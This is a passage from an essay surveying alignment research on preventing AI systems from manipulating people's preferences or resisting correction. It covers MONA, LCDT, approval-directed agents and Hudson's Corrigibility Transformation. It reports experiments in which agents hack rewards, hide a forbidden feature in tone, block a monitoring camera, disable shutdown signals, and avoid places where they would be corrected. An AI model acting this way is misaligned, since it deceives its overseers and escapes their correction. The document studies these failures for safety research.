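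A process is uninfluenceable if the right goal is a fact about the world that the agent can only discover. Formally, if μ stands for a way the world might be, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum covers every μ the agent considers possible. The agent's actions can affect what evidence it sees, but not which goal is right in a given world. If the child is sure that the parents agree, but doesn't know on what, asking either of them simply reveals the answer.

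Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect honest evidence to shift their beliefs in a direction chosen beforehand, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on whom the child asked, and no fact about the world settles it.

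An agent can exploit this gap. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

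Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of possible worlds, that has the same average goal after every history and therefore leads to the same best behaviour. But the goals in the new process can be strange, so the equivalence doesn't make an unriggable process sensible. For the child whose parents answer at random, if both would say "banker", the "true" goal becomes one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's.

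They also trained agents on a small grid with money and a stethoscope each one step from the start, in different directions. The father is also one step from the start and the mother is two, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. If it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it learns not to ask. It takes the money instead, for an expected reward of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). Under the doctor's goal, which is the right one, it gets -0.1, but it would have got 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope. An AI that expected its principal to say "stop" could have the same reason not to ask.

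### A film that reveals and a pitch that doesn't

An uninfluenceable travel assistant would treat the client differently from any assistant described so far. Suppose one client in four would love a cruise and value it at 10, while the rest would value it at 2, and everyone values walking at 6. Without more information, the assistant books the walk. If the honest film shows each client which group she belongs to, showing it is worth

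¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7,

so the assistant shows it. The pitch makes nearly everyone ask for a cruise, whether they would enjoy one or not. A request that follows the pitch is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and the pitch scores about 6. The assistant has a reason to help the client find out what she likes and no reason to sell her anything.

This works because the example assumes that each client already belongs to one of the two groups. If the film creates a taste for cruises in people who had no settled view, there is no earlier preference for it to reveal. The designers would then have to decide what counts as the right answer.

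Armstrong and colleagues have a general method for doing this, which they explain with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal, but one told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can, because it can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own note. The method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it brings back the do-nothing baseline or something like it.

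Making a learning process uninfluenceable conflicts with corrigibility in a more basic way. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", but developers want a corrigible AI because they expect to get some of these things wrong.

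### Consulting every self who might result

Designers could consult all the people the client might become, instead of choosing one baseline. The Alignment Research Center sketches this approach in "Avoiding subtle manipulation", an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

The sketch builds on a chain of delegation. People can't judge an AI's plans for the distant future, but they can judge whether a possible version of themselves tomorrow is safe and well. So a person picks the future self they would most like to delegate to, that self picks another, and so on. Each person only has to make simple judgements, such as preferring a self who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. The AI then chooses the action it predicts the last delegate would like.

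A subtle enough manipulation would pass all of these checks. The Center imagines a man who watches a ten-second advert, picked by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later he decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can look back over those five years and find nothing wrong. If the AI goes by his opinion, it will conclude that the advert did him good.

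The proposed solution relies on the fact that this kind of manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it. Before he watched anything, the man would have been indifferent between many possible adverts. Nearly all the versions of him who saw a different advert think a world full of paperclips would be bad. The AI should therefore go by the average view of all the versions who looked equally good to him beforehand. It doesn't need to know how the advert worked, or even that anyone manipulated him.

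The Center also wants someone who does not live in a possible future to judge it. Otherwise, an AI that has to earn money for its principal in a competitive economy might find it easier to make the principal delighted to have very little.

### Cats, dogs and halves

A commenter on Byrnes's post gave a compact version of the rule, in which the AI takes an action only if the future selves who would result from all the available actions, taken together, like it. In the commenter's example, the AI can show someone a series of experiences that change how much they care about cats compared with dogs. The experience at step t shifts this preference by 1/2^t in whichever direction the AI chooses.

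Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, an AI that only had to please the self it produced could move this person anywhere up to 1 unit from where they began. After three experiences there are eight possible selves, at

−7/8, −5/8, −3/8, −1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

If each self has equal weight, the average is 0. With more experiences, the possible selves spread evenly between -1 and 1, and the average stays at 0. The AI gains nothing by showing the person only cat experiences, because it still has to act on the weighting the person started with.

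The result changes if the available experiences all push the same way. Suppose one powerful experience would move the person 1 unit towards cats, and nothing would move them towards dogs. If "has the experience eventually" and "never has it" get equal weight, the average is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5,

so the AI should act as if the person had moved half the distance.

The answer depends entirely on the assumption of equal weights. If the self who has the experience gets weight p, the average moves by p. The commenter suggested that p might be small if arranging the experience would take something complex and weird, and large if shielding the person from it would take something like that instead. Giving every available action the same weight isn't neutral either. If a travel assistant could word its pitch in 99 ways but state the plain facts in only one, it would average over 99 versions of the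 client who had read a pitch and one who hadn't.

How the result changes with p also depends on the rule for combining the selves. Under averaging it changes gradually as p rises, whereas under a majority vote it would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as p passed one half.

In the holiday example, the clients who had read one unusually effective pitch would be outvoted, as they should be. But if few of the available actions involved showing the honest film, the clients who had seen it would be outvoted too. The chain of delegation can prevent this. If the client can tell in advance that the film is honest, she may prefer to delegate to the version of herself who has watched it, so she no longer sees the two groups as equally good. This helps only with information whose value she can recognise before she has it.

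### Where averaging goes wrong

An unusual result can also come from conditions people need to think clearly. The Center gives the example of air. Suppose people stay sane only in roughly the atmosphere they are used to, and most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad, too subtly for an outsider to notice. Most of the possible selves would then be mad, and averaging would favour their conclusions.

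The Center would correct for this with a presumption in favour of the conditions humans have adapted to. It avoids favouring whatever would have happened by default, because the default might include manipulation by someone else.

Protecting people from other manipulators is harder. The paperclip marketer isn't under the AI's control, so the AI would have to consider what the marketer might have done instead, as well as its own alternatives. The Center doesn't know whether anyone could get reliable answers to such questions from an AI. It offers the whole approach as its current best guess and expects "a ton of complications" in formalising it.

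The commenter recalled that Lukas Finnveden, who kept working on the idea, had come to think the problem was harder and that the appendix's sketch wouldn't be enough. The commenter guessed that the method would produce garbage in the limit of very superintelligent minds if it only ever deferred to future humans. It might still work in practice if an aligned AI were available, because people could delegate to it before reaching that point.

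Another commenter wanted to average over possible futures in a similar way, but pointed out that people's values also determine which futures should count. The values and the list of acceptable futures would have to be worked out together, each adjusted to fit the other until neither changed. A future that was alien to the resulting values might be left out of the average.

### Which changes of mind to trust

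Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asks whether people would now defer to the opinions they will hold later. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. The principle, roughly as Briggs states it in *Distorted Reflection*, is that your present credence in a claim (how strongly you believe it) should equal your expected future credence. If you think tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave you 80% or 20% sure of rain, you should be 50% sure today. An unriggable learning process satisfies the same kind of equation, with goals in place of beliefs.

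The principle has obvious exceptions. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will cloud his judgement, so he has no reason to adopt his later opinions now. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most of his critics' examples resembled this story. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski adds everyday cases. A year from now you will know less than you do today about what you had for lunch yesterday, and you shouldn't defer to your drunk self. The law partly reflects this, since a contract signed while drunk may be unenforceable.

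Demski calls a way of changing one's mind legitimate if it deserves this kind of deference. His example for preferences is heroin, which many people don't want to try even though they predict they would enjoy it and want more. They don't treat that later desire as a discovery about what is good for them. By contrast, the client might well trust a version of herself who had seen the film to choose her holiday.

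This applies to an AI's own opinions as well as its principal's. An AI might fully trust whatever its developers will train it to believe. If it expects them to conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it will shut down on Tuesday. Demski compares this to a phone call from the future. But the AI may also expect that if it manipulates the developers, they will train it to approve of the manipulation. It trusts that future opinion too, so it has no objection to manipulating them.

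Demski proposes that the AI trust later opinions only to the extent that it expects them to arise legitimately. Approval obtained through manipulation would then not count. The AI would have no reason to resist shutdown, and it would neither seek nor avoid legitimate feedback. But its corrigibility would depend on judging legitimacy correctly. If it mistook an honest change of mind for the result of manipulation, it might ignore its principal. Demski regards this as a failure of training.

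Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complicated as human values, and lists dozens of features that might contribute to it. Examples include people having had a chance to object to an argument, several independent arguments agreeing, and nobody having optimised the reasoning towards a particular conclusion. On this view, having no stake in what someone ends up wanting is one part of influencing them legitimately, so an AI could have no such stake and still mislead people in other ways.

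A definition that missed a few methods of manipulation could be catastrophic, so Demski hopes that an AI and its developers can start with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy and keep improving it. One commenter doubted that this process would converge on one idea of legitimacy. People disagree about which changes are legitimate, so slightly different starting points might lead to results that each side would reject.

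Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" is probably a more helpful word than "not manipulating". But he thinks it describes a complicated mixture of things people want from their dealings with AI, and he doubts the mixture has an exact definition.

### Free will and the case against an exact definition

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls an exact definition of a concept its "True Name". Byrnes wants a True Name for manipulation that would survive a capable AI searching for loopholes and still apply as the AI's understanding of the world changed. He argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that there probably isn't one, because the ordinary concept of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will.

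When we watch someone reach for a cup of coffee, we can't predict each movement of their hand, but we can predict that they will end up drinking it. We explain this by saying that they want the coffee. Byrnes thinks we intuitively treat this wanting as having no cause of its own, and see ourselves in the same way, as the source of our decisions. If we learn of an earlier cause, such as a hormone released by an empty stomach, the decision seems a little less ours. We call it manipulation when a person's action seems to come from someone else's will.

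But even our deepest desires have causes in our biology and circumstances, including what other people have told us. Good advice and lies can both cause a desire, so we can't distinguish advice from manipulation by tracing the desire back to its causes. Byrnes adds that the better you can predict someone, the less sense it makes to say that a choice was simply theirs.

He expects a very capable AI to predict people well and to see them as one more system that responds to whatever someone does to it. The idea of manipulation might then stop constraining its plans. Human examples don't reassure him, because people who become good at changing what others want generally use the skill and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership.

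A false intuition can be harmless. The moon seems to follow Byrnes when he walks at night, but he could still calculate lunar trajectories for NASA, and he would do so without using that intuition. Likewise, if an AI planned its dealings with people using a more accurate model of them, it might not use the concept of manipulation at all.

Several commenters thought that the concept could survive without this picture of free will. One pointed to control theory, where a system controls for something if it keeps pushing an error towards zero, which doesn't require anything to be uncaused. Another described deception as one agent telling another something false, the second predictably acting on it, and the first getting what it wants. Byrnes replied that an exact concept can overlap with a confused one. He had raised free will partly to show that an exact definition of manipulation might not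 exist. By contrast, we can be almost certain that the word "sock" refers to something real, even if we can't define it mathematically.

The commenters are right that a concept can be useful even if it arose from confusion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, for instance, doesn't require an uncaused will. But that definition also covers much honest advice, and the account of deception covers only falsehoods, so neither distinguishes honest persuasion from manipulation that uses true statements.

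Demski has also suggested a definition of agency, which he calls Vingean agency. Something is an agent to an observer who can predict its results more easily than its actions. A novice can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves, but can predict that the grandmaster will win. This definition depends on the limits of the observer's knowledge, but so does temperature, which would be useless to someone who could track every particle. Byrnes objects that a man brainwashed into wanting paperclips still counts as a Vingean agent when he carries out a clever plan to make them, so the definition doesn't measure what the brainwashing took from him.

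### An argument from the parts of a mind

In a reply to Byrnes, Wentworth gave what he considers the best argument that an exact definition exists. A general intelligence solves a hard problem by dividing it into smaller ones, so a natural design passes each subproblem to another copy of the same general problem-solver. One of these sub-solvers might achieve its own subgoal more efficiently by overwriting another's. If they did this all the time, the system could not carry out any complicated plan. A general intelligence built this way must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural solution, which human minds may already use without understanding it. He admits that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", since it gives a reason to expect a solution without describing one.

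He and David Lorell had made a fuller case in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025). Someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake won't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if they pursue the instrumental goal of buying cocoa, they must not melt the oven or smash the eggs on the way. Unlike the terminal goal, the instrumental one comes with unstated limits that protect the rest of the plan. In a restaurant with several chefs, those limits include putting the eggs back where the others can find them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that has only instrumental goals, with no terminal goal above them.

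A commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. The commenter saw no reason for such an AI to respect people who wanted something else, and expected it to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth and Lorell answered that the same limits should appear in plans for many different goals. The AI might build many robots, but only in ways that left other people's plans intact.

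Byrnes doubted Wentworth's account of separate sub-solvers. He imagined wanting to look nice tonight and having ten minutes to dry a wet sweater, when the only way to dry it in time is a hot dryer that would shrink it. On Wentworth's account, as Byrnes read it, the part of the mind responsible for drying might delete the goal of looking nice, so there must be some reason this doesn't happen. Byrnes's explanation is that the mind has no such independent part. Someone drying a sweater keeps the evening in mind, much as someone studying one corner of a large painting remains aware of the rest.

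Wentworth replied that deleting the other goal wouldn't help to dry the sweater. The drying part would take over more of the person's attention, and the evening would suffer as a side effect. People do often become absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but thought they later notice the failure and learn from it. The only lesson he could draw for AI was that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in the back of its mind, drop any idea that would bother them, and try to do better after a mistake. Many people already treat this as the obvious plan.

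Another commenter argued that Wentworth's point holds even if a mind works on one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. Both plans work by influencing a later self, so there must be some reason why only one comes to mind. A further suggestion was that minds would learn to resist odd tricks that overwrite their goals, but would stay open to evidence and argument, which are useful to them. Attempts to influence them would then come to look like ordinary discussion.

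These examples make it plausible that a working mind has to limit how its parts influence each other, but it is less clear that the same limits would protect a human principal. A sub-solver receives its subgoal from the larger plan, so there is a correct answer to what it should pursue, and manipulation is whatever pulls it away from that. A person deciding what to do with their life has no such answer. Byrnes makes a related point against Jacob Cannell's hope that an AI could learn what it means to avoid being manipulated itself and then apply the idea to humans. An AI that wants paperclips will guard that goal, as the newspaper's agent guarded its own, but unlike people, it isn't trying to work out what it wants.

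### Whether a definition is needed

One commenter thought that people could judge for themselves what counts as manipulation, without an exact definition. They could tell an instruction-following AI not to manipulate them and to report any borderline cases. If the AI also liked pink ponies, it might admit that it planned to keep making futures full of ponies sound attractive, and the user could tell it to stop.

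A second commenter replied that the AI might get more ponies by steering the user away from asking about manipulation, or by finding methods that the user's standards missed. The first commenter answered that an AI which sincerely wanted to follow the instruction would use its full intelligence to notice such methods. So the disagreement was partly about whether developers can train an AI to care more about its instructions than about ponies. Byrnes also worries about relying on human judgement, because an AI with goals of its own could gradually change what people regard as manipulation.

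## Agents that do not look ahead to their effect on people

An AI that gradually changes what people regard as manipulation has to plan ahead, because the change benefits the AI only later. Some designs therefore leave the AI's goal alone and limit which consequences it counts when choosing an action. If later approval doesn't count, the AI gains nothing by influencing the person who will give it.

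### Approval now

*Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) describes an imagined AI called Arthur with an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think are good, even if other moves are more likely to win.

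Arthur therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. Hugh still doesn't have to do the work himself, or even be present, because Arthur predicts most of his ratings. The Hugh that Arthur imagines can spend hours, with assistants and powerful computers, on a decision that takes Arthur a second. Christiano also expects this design's failures to be mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error.

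In one version, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh may enter afterwards. Christiano writes that Arthur will "make no effort to manipulate these judgments". Whether this is true depends on what Arthur predicts. Suppose the travel client rates messages out of 10, and a pitch for the cruise is certain to persuade her. If someone explained what the pitch would do to her before she read anything, she would give the plain facts 6 and the pitch 1. After reading the pitch, she would give the facts 3 and the pitch 9.

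If the assistant predicts how she would rate each message after receiving it, the pitch gets 9 and the facts get 6, so it sends the pitch. If it predicts how she would rate each message now, from a description, the pitch gets 1 and the facts get 6, so it sends the facts, and Christiano's claim holds.

The version that learns from later ratings is less clear. Arthur makes a single forecast of Hugh's later opinions and judges every action by it, and Christiano notes that the forecast depends on what Arthur expects itself to do. If an assistant expects to send a client the facts, it forecasts that she will prefer them, and so it sends them. The same happens if it expects to make the pitch. In neither case does the assistant choose its message in order to change her, but either expectation comes true, and the rule doesn't favour the better one. Christiano says he wouldn't want to use this version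 when the stakes are high.

If a person rates actions from descriptions, an assistant that writes its own descriptions might word them to win high ratings. Christiano's remedy for mistaken ratings is to have the assistant choose its internal steps by approval as well. The person wouldn't approve of a search for wordings that fool them, so the assistant wouldn't run one. Christiano thinks the most important question for further research is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent like this without giving it internal goals.

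Actions with different effects on people can also earn equally high approval. Two accurate summaries of the same holidays might both earn an 8, even if one leaves most clients wanting a cruise. The assistant has no reason to prefer either, so a habit left over from training may determine which one it writes. People in zhukeepa's story also approved of every step on the way to permanent bliss.

The overseer may not be the person whom the AI influences. If the manager of a cruise line rates the messages that an approval-directed assistant sends to clients, and likes the ones that make them want cruises, the assistant will send those. It will then be optimising for what clients end up wanting, because the manager is.

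The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur drives across, since that is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh should instead rate driving onto an unsafe bridge very low. Similarly, an overseer who rated the best message 1 and every other message 0 would encourage an AI to take small risks of seriously harming someone's judgement.

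### Training without credit for later rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try out actions and strengthening whatever led to high reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent hacks that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a later reward.

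At step i, ordinary training teaches an agent to maximise

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …,

which is its present reward plus all the later rewards it can expect. MONA instead scores the action on

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would. The overseer has to make this estimate without waiting to see what happens, because otherwise the agent could earn approval by arranging the results.

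Suppose the travel assistant will talk to a client four times. If it starts with a useful question, she rates each conversation 6, for a total of 24. If it starts with flattery, she rates the first conversation 5, but she becomes less critical and rates the other three 8, for a total of 29. Ordinary training favours the flattery because its total is higher. If the overseer's estimate is the same for both, MONA compares only the first ratings, 6 and 5, and favours the question.

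But if she likes the flattery and rates it 7 straight away, MONA favours it too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't solve sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, because a single reply is enough to earn the reward. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the present approval, so it still has a reason to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

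### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then earns reward by writing a program that passes them. An automatic rater checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same easy test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

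In the second task, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicts the right answer every time, while income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were nearly perfect. It had learned to describe the same finances more warmly for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and to base its decisions on the tone. The MONA model was right about 70% of the time, the best possible without using nationality.

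In the third task, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data released by Farquhar and colleagues. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

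Those results used an ideal overseer, computed from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned much. It's too early to say whether a learned overseer would still be safe with an agent trained for long enough to be useful.

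The loan task also includes the closest thing to a test of persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each summary based on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy used nationality without either of them mentioning it. Although each agent was scored on only a single step, it could still learn to sway the reader because approval depended on the reader's reaction. A company would create the same incentive if it approved its chatbot's messages by checking whether customers then bought something.

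None of the tasks includes a person whose preferences change. The automatic raters stay the same throughout, and the two language-model tasks have only two steps. The experiments support a fairly narrow claim, that an agent won't learn to take actions that set up later rewards if training gives it no credit for doing so. This matters for corrigibility, since an AI might otherwise spend months winning its overseer's trust. But the experiments don't show how much a capable AI could change someone's mind within one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm, and that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems. A single persuasive message might already be too large a step.

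MONA also comes with no guarantee. The actions that look best to people at each step might happen to lead to a hack. In their blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent might pick up goals of its own in training, then choose a single action that commits its future selves to them. The training doesn't reward such an action, but doesn't prevent it either.

### What short-sightedness costs

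An agent trained with MONA can be better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent will do at least as well as a human expert if the overseer's estimates equal the future reward the expert would earn. If the estimates are those of a perfect player, the agent will play perfectly. In practice, however, overseers miss good ideas. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

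They accept this drawback when the measured reward is unreliable, since an incomprehensible plan might be brilliant or a hack. For the systems available in early 2025, they advised developers to rely on monitoring instead. The same drawback applies to advice, where an assistant trained with MONA might never learn an unusual way of explaining something that would have helped a client enormously, if the overseer couldn't see the point of it.

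### Starting again after each round

Developers usually keep training the same model as new feedback arrives. If the travel assistant has made its clients fonder of cruises, its next cruise recommendations will get better ratings, so the model is rewarded for having influenced them. One suggestion is to train a new model after each round of feedback and discard the old one. The better ratings then go to a model that didn't influence the clients.

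This removes the incentive to change clients for the sake of later rounds, but not the incentive to influence them within a round. If clients give their ratings after reading the pitch, the fresh model will learn from those ratings that pitches raise ratings. It will also inherit clients whose tastes have already shifted, and learn to serve those tastes. The developers also have to carry something over, such as the training method or the examples that seemed to work best. If they keep whatever led to good ratings several rounds later, their choices will again reward changing people, as happened when Krueger and colleagues copied their most accurate networks.

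An old model with goals of its own might still try to help its successor if it predicted that the successor would share those goals. Training a large model from scratch is also expensive, so developers would be tempted to do it less often as models grew.

### An agent that assumes nobody will react

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes changing how an agent reasons rather than how it is trained. An agent that follows ordinary causal decision theory picks the action with the best expected effects. An agent that follows LCDT, short for "lonely" causal decision theory, does the same, but first cuts every link in its model through which its action would affect another agent's decisions or its own future ones. In place of those links, it uses a fixed expectation about its own behaviour to predict what other agents will probably do.

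In one test problem, an agent has to match a human's choices over several rounds. If it gets every early round wrong, the human will copy it in the last round, where the prize is large enough to outweigh the earlier losses. An ordinary causal agent deliberately gets the early rounds wrong so that the human will be predictable in the last one. An LCDT agent assumes that its choices can't affect the human's, so it tries to match the human in every round.

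In another problem, an agent can't tell whether it is still in training. If it misbehaves in training, it earns a reward of 1 and the developers stop it, but if it misbehaves after release, it earns 4. An ordinary causal agent will sometimes behave well to reach the larger reward. An LCDT agent ignores how its overseer would respond, so it misbehaves at once. The designers want this because they can catch the misbehaviour during training.

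The same assumption makes the agent nearly useless for ordinary work with people. According to the proposal, it "cannot even ask a human to open a door", because it doesn't believe that asking will make any difference. One commenter pointed out that if a human supplies the agent's reward, every action looks equally good to it. The proposal is to use such agents to imitate people instead. An agent can predict what a thoughtful person would say and output the same thing without needing to influence anybody.

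An agent that ignores people's reactions can also be dangerous. Suppose a robot has to test the fire alarm in a theatre. It has no reason to wait until the audience has gone home, because it assumes that everyone will stay in their seats. It may still know that people run from fire alarms, since LCDT cuts the links only when the agent is choosing what to do. Such an agent would also see no point in warning anyone. The travel assistant would keep quiet about the landslide, assuming that the client would make the same choice either way.

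LCDT also protects people's decisions but not their wants. Suppose one action by the assistant both sends the client a pitch and books her a cruise. The pitch changes her taste, which affects how much she enjoys the trip. If the assistant's model represents her taste as a fact about her rather than a decision, no link on this path leads into a decision, so LCDT cuts none of them. The assistant can then plan to make her like what it has booked. To prevent this, the designers would have to mark her whole mind as part of an agent.

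Every person would still have to be correctly marked as an agent. By the proposal's own account, all its guarantees fail if the AI models a human as a set of mechanical parts, none of which is an agent. Byrnes expects very capable AIs to model people in roughly this way. The proposal suggests training the AI to copy how people use the idea of an agent, since people tend to apply it too widely, which would be a mistake in the safe direction.

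Even then, an LCDT agent can make some long-term plans. It could start building a factory because it expects its future self to finish the job. It doesn't think it can influence that future self, but it can make the remaining work easier.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

Methods such as MONA improve safety but reduce performance. Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation tries to avoid that loss by turning a long-range prediction into a short-range reward. It let an agent crossing a grid refuse a shutdown without penalty.

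Hudson gives every action a two versions, one that accepts corrections and one that refuses them. Let Q(a, refuse) be the total future reward, under the original goal, that the agent predicts if it takes action a and refuses any correction. The new reward is

Q(a, refuse) + δ, if the agent accepts corrections

Q(a, refuse), if it refuses them,

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent maximises this reward for the present step only.

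Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if corrections sent through the proper channels could no longer change the goal. Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible in this sense, as long as preserving the goal is not itself part of the goal. If the world also responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal, the transformed agent performs as well as the original would until the first correction arrives. Two further results cover agents that build other agents and agents that might tamper with their own goals. The first requires developers to know which actions create an agent that resists correction, which Hudson admits is a simplification.

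Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent walking towards a target crosses one square that may send a proper shutdown signal and another that may send an improper one. Buttons can disable either square. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformation accepted the proper shutdown in 89% when the improper square was active and in 92% when it was not. The signal arrives only 90% of the time, so these rates are about as high as possible. No other type of agent accepted it in more than 10% of runs. Agents that had no way to refuse mostly learned to disable the signal instead, in 62.5% and 80% of runs.

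In the second world, an agent picks fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers a correction that teaches it to pick only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these corrections. The transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98%, depending on how much fruit there was. Once again, agents that couldn't refuse corrections found another way to avoid them. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 unripe fruits under supervision per run, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. They had learned to avoid the places where someone would correct them, much as an AI might learn to avoid subjects that make its principal think about switching it off.

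Hudson's definition covers persuasion when its only purpose is to prevent a correction. If an AI has to give up something to talk its principal out of a correction, the transformation removes its reason to do so. But the definition compares the agent with one whose goal is already safe from correction, and that agent might have other reasons to persuade people. To get a bigger budget for winning subscribers, for example, the newspaper's agent could convince the editors that growth matters more than loyal readers. It would do the same if nobody could rewrite its goal, so its goal still counts as corrigible. The editors would then be less likely to rewrite the goal, and if they never tried, the agent's willingness to accept a correction would make no difference.

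The proof also assumes that the AI loses nothing by refusing to stop. Suppose a task is worth 10 to an AI, and its principal will want to stop it half the time. If the AI refused, the principal would cut the power, and the AI would get nothing. It would therefore predict only 5 for refusing. If it could persuade the principal to let it continue by giving up 1 point, it would predict 9, so the transformed reward would favour persuasion. To avoid this, the developers must either treat cutting the power as a proper channel, which the AI could also refuse, or ensure that the AI never expects anyone to cut the power.

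MONA and Hudson's method both score an agent on one step at a time. MONA leaves out any later reward that the overseer didn't foresee, whereas Hudson's method includes the whole predicted future in the present reward, which is why it keeps the original goal's performance. So if the original goal would reward the travel assistant for spending a month cultivating a client's taste for cruises, Hudson's transformed goal will reward it for starting today.

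## The objection that the AI still shapes preferences without aiming to

The designs described so far take away an AI's reasons for changing what people want, but they don't stop it from doing so. An assistant that talks to a client every week will affect her tastes whether or not it gains anything from the change. If she ends up wanting something she would once have hated, the fact that nobody intended this may not make it much better.

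This objection contains at least four arguments that need separate replies. They concern side effects, variables that stand in for a person's preferences, the persuasive power of a very capable AI, and pressures that favour influencing people even when the AI does not aim to.

### A slightly cheaper pitch

Under a path-specific objective, which scores each message as if it couldn't change the client's preference, the cruise pitch and the plain facts both scored 6. Suppose the pitch takes 0.1 points less effort to write because the assistant can copy most of it from the cruise line's brochure. The pitch now scores 6.1, so the assistant sends it. The client then has a 90% chance of coming to want a cruise, the same as if the assistant had set out to sell her one.

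An assistant scored on her final satisfaction would have gained 3.7 points by pitching. The indifferent assistant gains only 0.1, but a maximiser will act on any gain, however small. Indifference removes one consideration, so the remaining ones determine what the assistant does, even if they are trivial.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this, so their method requires preferences stable enough to withstand influence that the AI isn't aiming for. If an AI could harm something deliberately, it might also harm it by behaving the same way for unrelated reasons. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and people have to establish it by observation. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for political beliefs, and for isolated systems such as the program that computes a reward. But they note that the assumption could fail if the articles that most interest someone,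 given their present views, are also the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender would then recommend those articles even if it had no incentive to radicalise anyone.

One reply is that an assistant choosing messages for unrelated reasons will rarely hit on a powerful one. But if one message in a thousand would change what the client wants, the chance that a thousand messages include at least one that changes her is

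1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Still, those changes would have no particular direction, and she would have time between them to think or talk to her sister. Much of the influence people have on each other is like this.

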